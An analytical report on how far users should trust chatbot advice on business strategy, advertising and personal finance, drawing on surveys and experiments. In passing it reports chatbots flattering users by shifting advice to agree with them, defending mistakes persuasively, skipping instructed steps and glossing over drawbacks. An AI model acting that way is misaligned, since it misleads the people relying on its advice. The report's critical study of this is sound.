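A quick check can lower a user's trust as well as raise it. The students in *What Shapes User Trust in ChatGPT?* trusted ChatGPT most for coding and summarising, where a user can run the program or compare the summary with the original. They trusted it little for citations, though these are also easy to look up. One student said he had begun to trust ChatGPT for gathering information until he looked up its references and found that they didn't exist. Checking lowered his trust and brought it closer to the system's performance.

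Users learn more slowly from late outcomes, and the delay is only part of the reason. Suppose the owner wonders whether her chatbot gives good campaign advice 90% of the time or only 50%. If she could see directly that one piece of advice was bad, the odds that the true rate is 50% would rise fivefold, because a chatbot with that rate gives bad advice five times as often (50% against 10%).

In practice she sees only sales. Suppose a campaign based on good advice succeeds 60% of the time and one based on bad advice succeeds 40% of the time. A campaign would fail 42% of the time with the better chatbot and 50% with the weaker one, so each failure raises the odds that she has the weaker one by a factor of only about 1.2. She would need about nine failures in a row to learn as much as from one piece of advice she knew to be bad. At one campaign a month, that would take most of a year, and the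 developer might well have replaced the model by then.

Users who can't check a chatbot's advice may judge it by how well the chatbot has done a task they can check, such as writing formulas, though skill at one task is weak evidence of skill at another.

The owner can also check parts of the advice, even when no outcome will ever show whether the advice as a whole was right. One of Kim and colleagues' interviewees asked ChatGPT whether Tesla's first car came before or after the founding of Dropbox, and noticed that it gave two different years for the car. The interviewee questioned it about the individual facts over three more exchanges and reached the right answer. The owner could do the same with the competitors' prices and profit margins behind a recommendation. An error in any of them would give her a reason to doubt the conclusion, but even if they are all correct, the conclusion still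 depends on a judgement about her customers that she can't look up.

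## Advice on business strategy and marketing campaigns

A business can often find out within weeks whether a chatbot's marketing suggestions work, because improving a campaign means making many small choices, such as which headline to put on an advertisement, and counting the clicks or sales that follow. It may never find out whether the chatbot's strategic advice was right, because that advice usually concerns one large choice, such as whether a coffee firm should start selling to offices.

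Advice on marketing campaigns can be wrong more often than advice on strategy and still be useful, because campaigns are easier to test. Suppose a chatbot proposes ten headlines to the owner of a coffee business, and only two would sell more coffee than her current one. If she can test them all cheaply and accurately, she will keep those two, so advice that is wrong 80% of the time still makes her money. But she can't try ten strategies and keep the best, so if she is going to act on one recommendation about selling to offices, it needs to be right.

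She therefore needs little trust in a chatbot to use its ideas in a campaign she can test, because each headline puts little at risk and she can adjust her trust as the results come in. Strategic decisions produce few results she can learn from, so strong trust in a chatbot's strategic advice is harder to justify, even when the advice is good.

### Executives' use of AI for strategy

Most executives spend little time using AI. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed almost 6,000 senior executives in the US, UK, Germany and Australia. More than two-thirds used AI regularly, but the average was 1.5 hours a week, and a quarter did not use it at all. Charter reports slightly different figures from a talk by Nicholas Bloom, one of the researchers, in which 69% used AI for less than an hour a week, including 28% who never used it. For the overall average to reach 1.5 hours,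 the remaining 31% must have averaged at least 3.5 hours. The figures date from late 2025 and cover every use of AI at work, so most executives can't have been consulting it at length about strategy.

*Inside the C-Suite* (Capgemini Research Institute, 2026) surveyed 500 top executives in August and September 2025 about their use of AI in strategic decisions, such as entering a market or buying another company. 17% used AI as standard practice at several stages of these decisions, 42% used it selectively, and most of the rest were experimenting with it.

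The survey defined AI broadly enough to include older statistical systems, so a finance chief whose dashboard forecasts quarterly earnings could count as a user without ever discussing strategy with a chatbot. Only 29% of the executives said AI's main role was to extend or challenge their strategic thinking. Most used it for research, analysis and documents.

Nearly half of respondents (48%) reported above-average trust in AI for executive decisions, though only 5% trusted it fully. The survey defined trust as confidence that AI can perform tasks accurately and consistently, which is closer to perceived reliability than to willingness to risk the company on its advice.

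SAP's *New Research Finds That Nearly Half of Executives Trust AI Over Themselves* (2025) reports on a December 2024 survey, funded by SAP, of 300 US executives at companies with revenue of at least $1 billion. In it, 44% said they would override a decision they had planned to make because of AI's insights, and 38% said they would trust AI to make business decisions for them. By contrast, only 1% in Capgemini's survey said they tend to simply follow AI's recommendation when it contradicts their own judgement.

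The two results are compatible because SAP asked executives what they would do, while Capgemini asked what they usually do. An executive who once dropped a plan after AI found a flaw in it could be among SAP's 44% and still reject most AI advice she disagrees with. SAP's headline, that nearly half of executives trust AI over themselves, overstates what the survey asked.

The figure that 74% of executives trust AI over colleagues or friends for business advice comes from the same survey. The infographic *AI has a seat in the C-Suite* (2025) uses that wording, but the press release compares AI with "family and friends". Few executives have relatives who know much about their company's strategy, so the figure would be a much weaker sign of trust if the press release's wording is correct.

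Both companies sell AI products or services, and both surveys took place before the current models existed.

### When AI and an executive disagree

Capgemini asked what executives tend to do when AI contradicts them.

| Usual response | Share of executives |
|---|---|
| Share their reasoning with the AI and work towards a better decision | 39% |
| Discuss the recommendation with their team | 27% |
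| Have the AI redo the analysis or make a new recommendation | 17% |
| Override the AI | 16% |
| Follow the AI | 1% |

The first and third responses add up to 56%, and Capgemini describes them as collaborating with AI much as executives do with human decision-makers. But both involve going back to the system whose advice is in dispute. A sycophantic chatbot may change its advice to agree with the executive once they explain their reasoning. It may also defend a mistake more persuasively, a risk Capgemini itself mentions, citing Harvard research on "persuasion bombing".

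Asking for a new recommendation is also a problem if the executive stops when she gets the answer she wanted. Suppose each new attempt has a 30% chance of supporting her plan, whatever the plan's merits. The chance that at least one of three attempts supports it is 66%. Her team can be biased too, but its members may know things that she and the chatbot don't.

Agreement is also hard to interpret. Capgemini describes an AI called Ada that has a non-voting seat on the investing committee of General Atlantic, a growth equity firm. Ada analyses 45 years of the firm's deals and agrees with the committee 80–90% of the time. Both may be good at judging deals, Ada may have learned the firm's habits, including its bad ones, or most of the deals may be easy to judge. The firm would learn more from the 10–20% of cases where they disagree if it recorded both opinions and waited to see which was right,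 though that could take years with investments.

Executives seem more confident that AI speeds up decisions than that it improves them. In Capgemini's survey, 59% reported noticeable savings in time and cost, and 47% reported a noticeable improvement in quality. Those who used AI mainly to challenge proposed decisions were more likely to report benefits than those who used it for emails and notes. However, only about 6% of the sample, or roughly 30 people, used it mainly this way, and they were judging their own decisions.

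### How well chatbots predict what will work

A strategy depends on predictions about customers, costs and competitors, and firms are poor at making them. Bloom, Codreanu and Fletcher tested several ways to improve firms' forecasts. Making more use of data and paying for accurate forecasts helped modestly at the time, training had no measurable effect, and none of these methods improved forecasts in later rounds. Economists they surveyed had expected about half the inaccuracy and bias they found. A chatbot could therefore make many mistakes and still forecast better than the people it advises.

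LLMs have biases of their own, though. Chen, Green and colleagues (2025), in *What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns?*, asked LLMs to forecast short-term share returns. Returns on individual shares tend to reverse, but the models expected recent trends to continue. Their forecasts were also too optimistic and their ranges too narrow. Subscriber numbers behave differently from share prices, but the coffee firm's owner should still be wary if a chatbot uses three good months to forecast a fourth with great precision.

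Another bias is ChatGPT's tendency to predict that almost any idea will work. *Unstable Intelligence*, an article in *Rutgers Business Review*, tested whether ChatGPT could predict if studies had supported their hypotheses. GPT-5 Mini was right about 80% of the time. But when a study had found no significant effect, ChatGPT was right only 13.6% of the time in 2024 and less than 17% in a later test.

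Approval from such a model is weak evidence that an idea will succeed. If it approves every good idea and 84% of bad ones, its approval should raise a 50% chance of success only to 54%. This result may not apply to current chatbots or business plans, because GPT-5 Mini is a small, older model and the ideas it judged were academic hypotheses. The owner could check a current chatbot for the same bias by asking it to judge a few of her past ideas, including some that failed, without telling it what happened.

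### Business advice for entrepreneurs in Kenya

The best evidence on whether following a chatbot's business advice pays comes from a field trial in Kenya. *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (Otis, Clarke and colleagues, 2024) reports the results for 640 owners of small businesses, ranging from poultry farms to internet cafés. The typical owner was 26 and had been in business for a year.

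In August 2023, the researchers gave 322 of the business owners, chosen at random, unlimited use of a WhatsApp assistant built on GPT-4. It answered each question with three to five numbered suggestions, and owners could type a number to hear more about one. The other 318 received links to business training guides, which almost nobody seems to have used. The researchers surveyed all the owners about their revenue and profits three times before the trial and four times afterwards, up to early November.

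On average, the assistant had no detectable effect. But the researchers had also planned in advance to compare businesses that were doing well before the trial with those that were doing badly. According to the version published in *Management Science*, the assistant made the weaker half perform nearly 10% worse, a statistically significant loss, while the stronger half may have gained more than 15%. That gain narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance, so the stronger businesses may have benefited less than estimated, or not at all.

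Weaker and stronger businesses asked similar questions, received similar advice and were about equally likely to act on it, but they chose different suggestions. Weaker businesses were especially likely to cut prices or spend more on advertising. Stronger ones more often made changes that suited their business, such as finding another source of power during blackouts or stocking a car-wash detergent that customers wanted.

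One conversation in the trial's appendix shows how sensible-sounding advice can be dangerous. A milk seller from the weaker half had raised prices after the supplier did, and was losing customers. The researchers had instructed the assistant to learn about a business before giving advice, but it immediately offered five suggestions. When the seller asked for more on flexible pricing, its ideas included giving a free litre to anyone who bought ten.

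Whether this is a good idea depends on the seller's margin, which the assistant never asked about. Suppose milk sells for 100 shillings a litre.

| Cost per litre | Profit on ten litres | Profit with an eleventh litre free |
|---|---|---|
| 60 shillings | 400 shillings | 340 shillings |
| 90 shillings | 100 shillings | 10 shillings |

At the lower cost, the offer could pay for itself by bringing in a few more customers, but at the higher cost the seller would need ten times as many bulk sales to earn the same profit. The appendix doesn't show whether the seller tried the offer, but it notes that another of the assistant's ideas, selling yoghurt, failed.

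Otis and colleagues conclude that the assistant's suggestions varied in quality and that only the stronger owners were good at choosing among them. This is plausible, but their analysis of what owners chose was exploratory, and they could randomly assign only the assistant, not the owners' judgement. Weaker businesses may also have had less money to carry out the better ideas, or thinner margins that made the same price cut more harmful.

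The researchers also warned the owners that the assistant might give incorrect or unhelpful advice, and told them to think carefully about what to use. A general warning can make people more cautious, but it doesn't help them identify which of five suggestions to be cautious about.

The trial used a model from 2023 and followed businesses for less than three months, so it can't show what current chatbots would do or whether slower changes helped later. Even with 640 businesses and seven surveys, it couldn't establish whether the average effect was positive or negative, so an owner with only one business to observe can learn little from her own results.

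### Advertisements made with AI agents

Researchers can study advertising by producing thousands of advertisements and measuring how the public responds. For *Collaborating with AI Agents*, Ju and Aral (2025) recruited 2,234 people in October 2024 to make advertisements for a think tank's annual report. They randomly paired each person with either another participant or an AI agent built on GPT-4o. Each pair had 40 minutes to chat, write text and choose or generate images in a shared workspace. The agent could do everything a person could except submit the finished advertisement.

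In one experiment, people working with an AI made 50% more advertisements each than people working with another person (roughly 5.8 compared with 3.9). A pair of people still made more in total (about 7.7) than one person with an AI. Nobody worked alone, so the experiment can't show how much the AI added to what one person could do.

A separate group of 1,168 people rated the advertisements on a seven-point scale. Advertisements made with AI scored 0.3 points higher than the others for text and 0.1 points lower for images. The raters thought they were equally likely to click on either kind.

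Ju and Aral then ran about 2,000 of the advertisements on the social network X, where they received almost five million views and 7,546 clicks. The AI-assisted advertisements did about as well as the others on click rate, cost per click and the time people spent reading the report. The margin of error for the AI-assisted advertisements ranges from 6% fewer clicks to 4% more. An extra point of text quality raised the click rate by only about 3.5%, so the AI's advantage of 0.3 points corresponds to about one extra click for every hundred clicks.

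The researchers also had an AI rate the advertisements, and it predicted more clicks for those made with AI. Human raters did not, and the results on X did not support the AI's prediction. A company that asks a chatbot to choose between a person's advertisement and one written with AI may therefore be steered toward the AI-written one without good reason.

#### How people came to delegate

The experiment also shows trust turning into reliance over a short period. Nobody told participants whether their partner was a person or an AI, but 94.5% of those working with an AI realised. Participants with an AI partner left 58% of the text work to it, while people paired with each other necessarily averaged 50%. The AI's share of the text was 6.6 percentage points higher around the times when participants praised its work, but praise for a human partner had no such association. Ju and Aral think people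 discovered what the AI was good at and then gave it more to do.

No advertisement had run at that stage, so participants could judge the work only by reading it. Their growing reliance seems to have been reasonable for text, which independent raters also preferred, but the clicks that might have justified that reliance came three months later.

The texts people produced with AI were also more alike, and those who delegated more produced less varied work. This is a drawback for anyone who plans to test several versions and keep the best. If the chatbot's ten headlines are nearly identical, even a perfect test can't find one that is much better than the rest.

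The images might turn out differently today. The agent used DALL-E 3, an image generator that newer systems have since overtaken.

### How large a test has to be

Campaign results arrive quickly, but they can be too noisy to use. Ju and Aral's advertisements each received about 2,500 views and, at an average click rate of 0.14%, fewer than four clicks, so a difference between any two would mean almost nothing. The researchers could compare the two kinds of team only because they had nearly a thousand advertisements from each.

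The table below shows roughly how many views it would take to detect a difference between two advertisements if one had a true click rate of 0.14% and the other a higher one. It assumes an 80% chance of detection at the usual 5% significance threshold and a price of $7.53 per click, the experiment's average.

| True advantage of the better advertisement | Views needed for each | Cost of testing both |
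|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.2 million | $26,000 |
| 50% | 56,000 | $1,500 |
| 100% | 17,000 | $530 |

A small firm can therefore find out whether a new headline doubles its click rate, but not whether it raises the rate by a tenth. A large retailer can test for small improvements and base its trust in a chatbot's headlines almost entirely on the results. The coffee firm's owner will often have to use her judgement for campaigns too, or test a few very different ideas instead of many similar ones.

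Clicks are also only a substitute for what she wants. A headline promising free coffee would probably get the most clicks but lose money on each customer. If she asks a chatbot to raise the click rate, it may do so without raising profit. Measuring profit from new subscribers would be better, but fewer people subscribe than click, so the test would have to be larger still. And since the platform decides who sees each advertisement, one version may do better because it reached a more interested audience.

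### Marketers, customers and AI

Marketing chiefs seem fairly positive about AI. In Capgemini's survey, 68% of them reported noticeable gains in creativity, compared with 53% of all executives. They also expressed more trust in AI than chief executives, finance chiefs and operating chiefs, who expressed the least. These questions concerned strategic decisions, and a marketer may well trust a chatbot to draft copy but not to set a budget. Each role also had few respondents.

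Some marketers use AI to stand in for the customer. Capgemini describes how Kipp Bodnar, HubSpot's marketing chief, has AI read his emails from the perspective of, for example, the owner of a manufacturing company with 100 employees. This may well help him notice a confusing sentence. Treating the AI's reactions as market research is riskier. Poets&Quants' *New Harvard Business School Research Takes Aim at Some of AI's Biggest Assumptions* (2026) covers a working paper by James Brand, Ayelet Israeli and Donald Ngwe, who found that LLMs sometimes give answers close to those of human survey respondents but can also produce "wrong-signed" results. That means predicting that customers will like a feature they dislike, or the reverse. The researchers recommend using LLMs to supplement studies of real people.

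Mistaking the direction of a customer preference is worse than misjudging its size. If customers would pay £1 more for compostable packaging and the chatbot estimates £2, a coffee firm may charge too much, but it is right to offer the packaging. If customers would pay less because they think the packaging keeps coffee less fresh, the same estimate leads the firm to spend money making its product less attractive.

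Customers' opinions of AI may matter too, if they learn that it wrote an advertisement. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (Noels, Rogiers and colleagues, 2024) reviews experiments in which LLMs were often as persuasive as people, and sometimes more so. It cites one study in which labelling political arguments as AI-generated could make them less persuasive. Readers may have particular reasons to object to AI in politics, so an advertiser can't assume that the effect would be the same for consumer products. But a test that doesn't tell customers AI wrote the advertisement may overstate how well it will do once they know.

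### A finance chief checks a colleague's campaign

Charter's Brian Elliott gave Batchelder the example of a finance chief who puts the marketing chief's campaign into ChatGPT and questions her about it. The finance chief trusts the chatbot over a colleague who knows the background and has worked on the plan for weeks.

The finance chief may have a good reason for this, since his colleague wants her plan approved and the chatbot has no stake in it. *The Shifting Influence* (2025), a study of 478 consumers, found a similar attitude in shopping. People preferred AI to social media influencers for products such as electronics, where they wanted objective advice. But the wording of a question can still bias the chatbot's answer. If he asks what is wrong with the plan, it will probably find something.

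Suppose the marketing chief of a larger coffee company plans to spend £300,000 on a spring campaign, with £180,000 going to online video and £120,000 to search advertising. According to her plan, video has been bringing in new customers for £45 each and search for £20 each. At those rates, the campaign would attract 4,000 customers through video and 6,000 through search.

The chatbot recommends moving £90,000 from video to search. It explains that the company would lose 2,000 customers from video and gain 4,500 from search, which would raise the total from 10,000 to 12,500. The finance chief can check every step, and the arithmetic is correct.

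However, £20 is the average cost of past search customers, and the decision depends on what the next ones would cost. Only so many people search for coffee subscriptions, and the company may already reach most of them. If additional search customers cost £60 each, the extra £90,000 would bring in 1,500, and the total would fall to 9,500. The marketing chief may know this because she tried doubling the search budget last year. Some people may also search for the company only because they have seen its videos, so cutting video could also reduce the number of search customers.

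A current chatbot may well raise these possibilities, especially if the finance chief asks what could make its recommendation wrong. But it can't identify which one applies unless someone gives it last year's results, so how much he trusts the chatbot should depend on the particular criticism.

| Possible criticism | What the chatbot can use | What it lacks | How to test it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The monthly budgets add up to more than £300,000 | The plan | Nothing | Add them up |
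| Search deserves more money | Average costs in the plan | The cost of additional customers | Change the split in some regions |
| The slogan is dull | General knowledge of advertising | How these customers respond | Run two slogans |
| The company should target students | General knowledge of the market | The company's past attempts and its capacity | Interview students, then run a small pilot |

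The finance chief could start by showing the criticisms to his colleague, who may quickly answer some of them. Her answers need evidence too. "We tried that last year" is more convincing if she shows the figures. Firms have a poor record at forecasting, so he has no reason to accept her predictions just because she knows the business.

He could also test the chatbot by giving it the plan for an old campaign that succeeded, with any mention of the results removed, and asking the same question. It should criticise this plan less severely. If it doesn't, its criticism of the new plan is weak evidence that the plan is bad, although any specific error it has found is still worth correcting.

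To address the dispute over video and search, the company could divide its budget as the chatbot recommends in a randomly chosen half of its sales regions and keep the original split in the others. After two months, it would compare the number of new customers in the two groups, including those who never clicked on an advertisement, since video may work without a click.

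## Trust in financial suggestions

A company can test advertising advice in half of its sales regions before relying on it everywhere. But someone who follows financial advice usually sees only one outcome, often years later, and that outcome depends heavily on luck. They may also need the money for a tax bill or retirement.

### Explanations, recommendations and trades

Financial help from a chatbot ranges from defining a term to spending the user's money.

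| Kind of help | Example for the coffee firm's owner | What the chatbot needs to do it well |
|---|---|---|
| General explanation | Explaining what a bond fund is | Correct facts, which are the same for everyone |
| Personal recommendation | Telling her to put her spare £40,000 in a bond fund | Her debts, tax bills and plans, and how much she can afford to lose |
| Executed trade | Buying the bond fund for her | The same information, plus permission to act and secure access to her money |

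The law usually regulates recommendations and trades but not general explanations. One reason is that people may act on a recommendation they cannot judge, while a trade moves money and can be expensive to undo. Regulators therefore expect an adviser to know the client. Ross and Lo (2026), in *One Size Fits None*, explain that a suitable investment recommendation must reflect the client's age, income, risk tolerance, investment horizon and need for ready cash. Morga (2026), in *20% of Americans are already using AI for financial advice*, adds that certified financial planners in the US, unlike AI tools, have a legal duty to give the most fitting advice.

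A general-purpose chatbot can explain bond funds and recommend one in the same conversation. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) does not regulate such chatbots, but a tool built specifically to give financial advice would probably fall within its remit, according to the FCA's *Young investors trust AI more than TV or celebrities* (2026). The same recommendation could therefore come with legal protection from one product but not from another. Scottish Financial News' *FCA weighs AI regulation as review warns of risks to financial consumers* reports that a review led by Sheldon Mills, an FCA executive director, recommended that the regulator consider within three to six months whether to cover general-purpose models.

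Many people who use AI for their finances wrongly believe they would have a formal route to redress if a general chatbot's investment advice went wrong. For the FCA's *AI Consumer Research*, the polling company Yonder surveyed 5,026 UK adults with bank accounts in April 2026. Only 40% knew that they would have no such route. Among people who used AI for their finances, 41% thought they would have one, compared with 21% of all respondents, so some of these users' trust may depend on a protection they don't have.

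People are more reluctant to use AI for saving and investing when it has more control. When asked about a hypothetical service, 34% said they would use one that made suggestions, 28% one that moved money with their permission each time, and 20% one that acted alone within limits they had set.

### How many people ask chatbots about money

Estimates of how many people ask AI about money range from about one in seven to almost half. The FCA's survey and a Gallup poll reported in Kemp's *Where Americans and Canadians Turn for Financial Guidance* are at the low end. El Issa and Renter's *Data: Americans Are Using Chatbots for Financial Advice* reports a higher figure from a Harris Poll for NerdWallet, a personal finance website. The highest estimate comes from *AI Financial Advice* by Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues (2026).

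| Survey | Who answered | Share using AI |
|---|---|---|
| FCA, April 2026 | 5,026 UK adults | 16% currently use it for at least one personal finance task |
| Gallup, March and April 2026 | 5,075 US adults aged 21 or over | 18% of those who sought financial guidance in the past year |
| NerdWallet, June 2026 | 2,003 US adults | 26% have asked a chatbot a personal finance question |
| Choukhmane and colleagues | About 1,000 US adults on Prolific | 48% used it for financial advice or information in the past three months |

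Gallup's 18% covers only the three-quarters of Americans who had sought guidance, so it is about 14% of all adults, not the 20% in Morga's headline. The 48% probably reflects people who take online surveys more than the population. Even so, use has grown quickly. In the FINRA Foundation's *The machines are coming (with personal finance information). Do we trust them?* (2024), only 5% of 1,033 US consumers said they used AI when making financial decisions.

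People's confidence in a source of financial guidance doesn't match how much they use it. In Gallup's poll, only 3% of Americans had a great deal of confidence in AI's financial expertise, and no more than 30% had at least some. While 79% had at least some confidence in financial advisers, only 32% of those who sought guidance went to one.

Among the FCA's respondents who had used AI when choosing investments, 78% said they compared its advice with other information, 18% followed its suggestion and 6% ignored it. Respondents could give more than one answer. Across six kinds of financial product, the share who followed AI's suggestion ranged from 14% to 25%.

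In the NerdWallet survey, 27% of those who had asked a chatbot about money had acted on its advice, or about 7% of all adults. Asked about the most recent time, 39% of those who acted said the advice had helped their finances, 29% said it had hurt and 32% saw no effect. One in five had acted immediately, without asking a follow-up question or checking elsewhere. These people were judging their own finances, and there were only about 130 of them, so the 39% figure has a margin of error of about eight points. NerdWallet earns money from the financial companies it features.

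An experiment in South Korea suggests that people follow AI's financial advice more than the FCA's figures imply. In *Do People Follow AI Advice?*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked 400 employees to divide an imaginary pension among 11 products. Each then saw either an aggressive or a conservative AI-generated recommendation and could change their choices. Eighty-one per cent made changes, and 95% of those employees moved towards the recommendation, typically about halfway.

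Each person saw one of two recommendations, chosen at random and not tailored to them. About 37% of the difference between the two still carried through to people's final portfolios. If one recommendation had put 40 percentage points more into shares than the other, the people who saw it would have ended up with about 15 points more in shares. The advice changed how much risk people took but had no detectable effect on their expected return per unit of risk. Adding a short rationale did not detectably change how closely they followed the advice.

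### Whether users can tell good advice from bad

Takayanagi, Izumi and colleagues (2025), in *Are Generative AI Agents Effective Personalized Financial Advisors?*, recruited 64 people at a university and analysed results from 60. Each participant played an imaginary investor, such as one who wanted a steady income from established companies. A chatbot first asked about the investor's preferences. Participants then discussed four companies with it, one at a time, and ranked the companies by how much they wanted to invest in each.

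A financial expert had scored the same shares against the investor's preferences, so the researchers could compare the participant's ranking with a correct one. They measured agreement with a rank correlation, which is 1 for the same order and −1 for the reverse order. Swapping two adjacent shares in a list of four gives 0.8.

Participants in both studies tried two versions of the chatbot and rated each out of 7. In one study, only one version received a summary of the investor's preferences before discussing the shares. In the other, both versions received the summary, but the researchers told one to be extroverted and the other to be conscientious.

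| Version | Match with expert's ranking | Understands my needs | Content to rely on it | Willing to use it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without preferences | 0.11 | 5.8 | 5.1 | 5.3 |
| With preferences | 0.31 | 5.7 | 5.2 | 5.5 |
| Conscientious | 0.26 | 5.5 | 5.0 | 4.9 |
| Extroverted | 0.12 | 5.5 | 5.2 | 5.5 |

Participants thought the chatbot without their preferences understood their needs just as well as the one that had them. They could easily make this mistake because they had told both versions what they wanted a few minutes earlier and could not see that one had lost the information. They thought the version with preferences provided more of the financial knowledge they needed, but the differences on the other six questions, including two about trust, could have been due to chance.

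The match with the expert depended heavily on the quality of the summary. When the chatbot recorded at least two of the investor's three preferences correctly, the match rose to 0.48, a statistically significant improvement on 0.11. When it recorded fewer, the match was −0.23, worse than ranking the shares at random. Takayanagi and colleagues conclude that a misinformed chatbot steers people towards the wrong shares. But some of the errors began with participants who confused terms such as "growth stock" and "value stock", and they might have ranked the shares badly with any adviser.

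Participants were more willing to use the extroverted chatbot again than the conscientious one. When both versions had recorded their preferences successfully, they were also more content to rely on the extrovert (5.2 against 4.7). The extrovert used more positive language and tended to overlook serious drawbacks. The paper describes the extrovert's advice as worse, but only 31 people took part, ranking four shares at a time, so the gap between 0.26 and 0.12 could easily be chance. It is safer to say that people preferred the extrovert although it gave them no better guidance. The chatbots ran on Llama-3.1 8B, a small, older model, and participants had no money at stake.

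As mentioned earlier, *How to build trust in answers given by Generative AI* (Zarifis and Cheng, 2024) found that human-like interaction builds trust when people ask vague financial questions, but not when they ask specific ones. The finding comes from 442 survey responses collected in France. A vague question might be how investments could make the person happier, and a specific one might be whether one share usually pays a higher dividend than another.

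The researchers estimated how strongly each of five factors was associated with trust, holding the other four constant. For human-like interaction, the association was 0.16 in the vague case and −0.06 in the specific case, and the second figure is too close to zero to count as an effect. Ease of use and support had the strongest association with trust in both cases (0.45 and 0.42), ahead of accuracy and usefulness (0.24 and 0.29).

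These results are now mostly of historical interest. Zarifis and Cheng submitted the paper in November 2023, when few people had much experience asking chatbots about money. The survey recorded opinions but didn't test how people reacted to real answers. People who rated one factor highly also tended to rate all five highly, which makes the factors' separate effects hard to estimate.

### How good the advice is

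In 2025 Which?, a UK consumer organisation, asked chatbots how to invest a "£25k annual ISA allowance". ISAs are tax-free accounts for savings and investments, and the annual limit was £20,000. ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot both gave advice without correcting the mistake.

In 2026 Which? put 15 common money questions to five free AI tools, and its researchers marked the answers. Accuracy scores ranged from 58% for ChatGPT and Perplexity to 67% for Google's Gemini. These are average marks, not the percentage of answers that were correct. The tools explained equity release well, but ChatGPT invented a savings product, and two others quoted tax rates that had been out of date since October 2024. Google objected that 15 questions were too few to be representative, and OpenAI said its own tests with search switched on gave different results.

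All five tools scored higher for clarity than for accuracy. Users can judge an answer's clarity themselves but may need an expert to spot its errors.

Chatbots seem better at broad, long-term advice. Choukhmane and colleagues asked their survey respondents to describe their finances and request advice on spending and investing. They fed these requests to GPT-5.2 and simulated the lives of 1,000 people who followed its advice every year from age 22. By age 30, virtually all of the simulated people had more than $10,000 in savings, whereas over a fifth of the real respondents in every age group had less. Nearly all of the simulated people also invested in shares, mostly through diversified funds, and gradually reduced the proportion of their investments that was risky after about 45. Standard economic theory recommends these patterns of saving and investing.

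The details of the advice were less impressive. Almost a third of the recommended saving rates were multiples of 10%, which suggests they came from rules of thumb more than calculation. When people lost their jobs and about half their income, the advice led them to cut their spending by a similar proportion, even if they had enough savings to avoid it. A more detailed request written by the researchers reduced some of these faults. The newer GPT-5.6 Terra gave advice similar to GPT-5.2's.

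Advice can also look personal when it isn't. Ross and Lo invented 1,000 clients, asked four OpenAI models to build a portfolio for each from the same 20 products, and measured which client facts best predicted the portfolios. In most of the models, the client's stated risk tolerance accounted for 57% to 88% of the predictive weight, and income hardly mattered. GPT-5.4, the newest and largest of the four, used the facts more evenly, so the problem may be shrinking.

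The coffee firm's owner could check whether a chatbot's advice is tailored to her by asking the same question in two new conversations and changing one important fact, such as whether she needs the money in ten months or ten years. If the answer barely changes, the advice isn't really tailored to her. Reading a single recommendation wouldn't reveal this, because it might mention a client's age and income even if the chatbot hadn't used them.

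The table shows these measures of quality beside what people say they trust. The size of the gap between them has no meaning, because quality is given in marks and trust as a share of people.

| | Measured quality | Measured trust |
|---|---|---|
| Explaining clearly | Marks of 63% to 71% (Which?) | 57% of UK adults trust AI to do this (FCA) |
| Being accurate | Marks of 58% to 67% (Which?) | 16% trust AI to avoid misleading information (FCA) |
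| Long-term planning | Broadly sound, with faults in the details (Choukhmane and colleagues) | 26% think AI gives reliable financial information or advice, and 57% of those who use it for finance (FCA) |
| Fitting the person | Mostly driven by stated risk tolerance (Ross and Lo) | Users rated advice with and without their preferences alike (Takayanagi and colleagues) |

The UK public trusts AI more to explain things than to get them right, and Which? also gave AI higher marks for explanation than for accuracy. People seem to have more trouble judging whether advice suits their own circumstances.

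### Why a gain is weak evidence of good advice

Suppose 1,000 business owners have each set aside £40,000 for a tax bill due in a year. A chatbot tells each of them to put all of the money into the shares of one small company, a different one for each owner. Each investment independently has a 60% chance of gaining 20% and a 40% chance of losing 30%.

After a year, about 600 owners have made £8,000 each, and about 400 have lost £12,000 each and can't pay their tax. Gains and losses both total £4.8 million, so the owners took a serious risk for an average gain of zero. A savings account paying 3% would have earned each of them £1,200 safely. The suggestion suited none of them, because none could afford to lose the money, but it looks right to the 600 who gained.

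If the owners took the same gamble three years in a row, about 216 would gain every time. To each of them, the chatbot would appear to have an excellent track record.

In the NerdWallet survey, 57% of the people who noticed any effect on their finances said it was good. The chatbot in this example would get about the same result, but so might one that gave everyone sensible advice in a mediocre year for investments. The survey therefore can't show which kind of advice people received.

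An individual investor can also learn very little about a chatbot's financial advice from a single gain, just as a firm can learn little about its marketing advice from one campaign. The coffee firm's owner would learn more by asking whether the advice was reasonable given the information she and the chatbot had at the time, including when she would need the money and how much she could afford to lose.

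### Financial literacy

Financial literacy, an understanding of concepts such as interest, inflation and risk, could protect people from bad advice. Someone who knows the ISA limit will spot the mistake that ChatGPT and Copilot missed. But 49% of Americans in the NerdWallet survey weren't confident they could judge whether a chatbot's financial advice was accurate.

Financial literacy can also affect the advice itself, because people who write their requests differently can get different advice. In simulations by Choukhmane and colleagues, investors had about 5% more wealth at 60 when the requests came only from people with high financial literacy than when they came from people with low literacy. The main reason was that GPT-5.2 recommended putting more into shares. This isn't necessarily better advice, since shares are riskier and the less literate group may have asked for safer investments.

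Knowing that AI makes mistakes may not be enough to protect people. In July 2026 the FCA surveyed 666 people in the UK aged 18 to 40 who had investments or were considering them. Of these, 86% understood the need to check AI's sources, but 38% thought it was fine to make an investment decision based solely on AI's output, so at least 24% held both views.

In the FCA's larger survey, nearly half of those who had sought debt advice used AI for it, as did about a third of those choosing pensions or investments. People often want an expert's help with these subjects, so the findings give some support to the idea that people turn to chatbots when they know little about money. But people with poor financial literacy were no keener than average on AI that makes financial recommendations (37% would use it, compared with 36% of everyone). Willingness was higher among the financially vulnerable (46%)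 and people with household incomes of at least £100,000 (48%).

Money trouble may therefore be a stronger motive than lack of knowledge. In Gallup's poll, 21% of financially stressed Americans who sought guidance used AI and 14% used a professional adviser. Among those whose finances supported the life they wanted, 15% used AI and 60% used an adviser. Cost is one likely reason, and embarrassment may be another. In the NerdWallet survey, 28% of those who asked chatbots about money wanted an answer without being judged. Zaino's *AI Financial Advisors and the Surprising Ways We Put Trust in AI* describes research by Eric So, Abigail Sussman and Fiona Yang in which people considered human advisers more competent than AI, but the fear of being judged could make them hold back facts that a human adviser would need.

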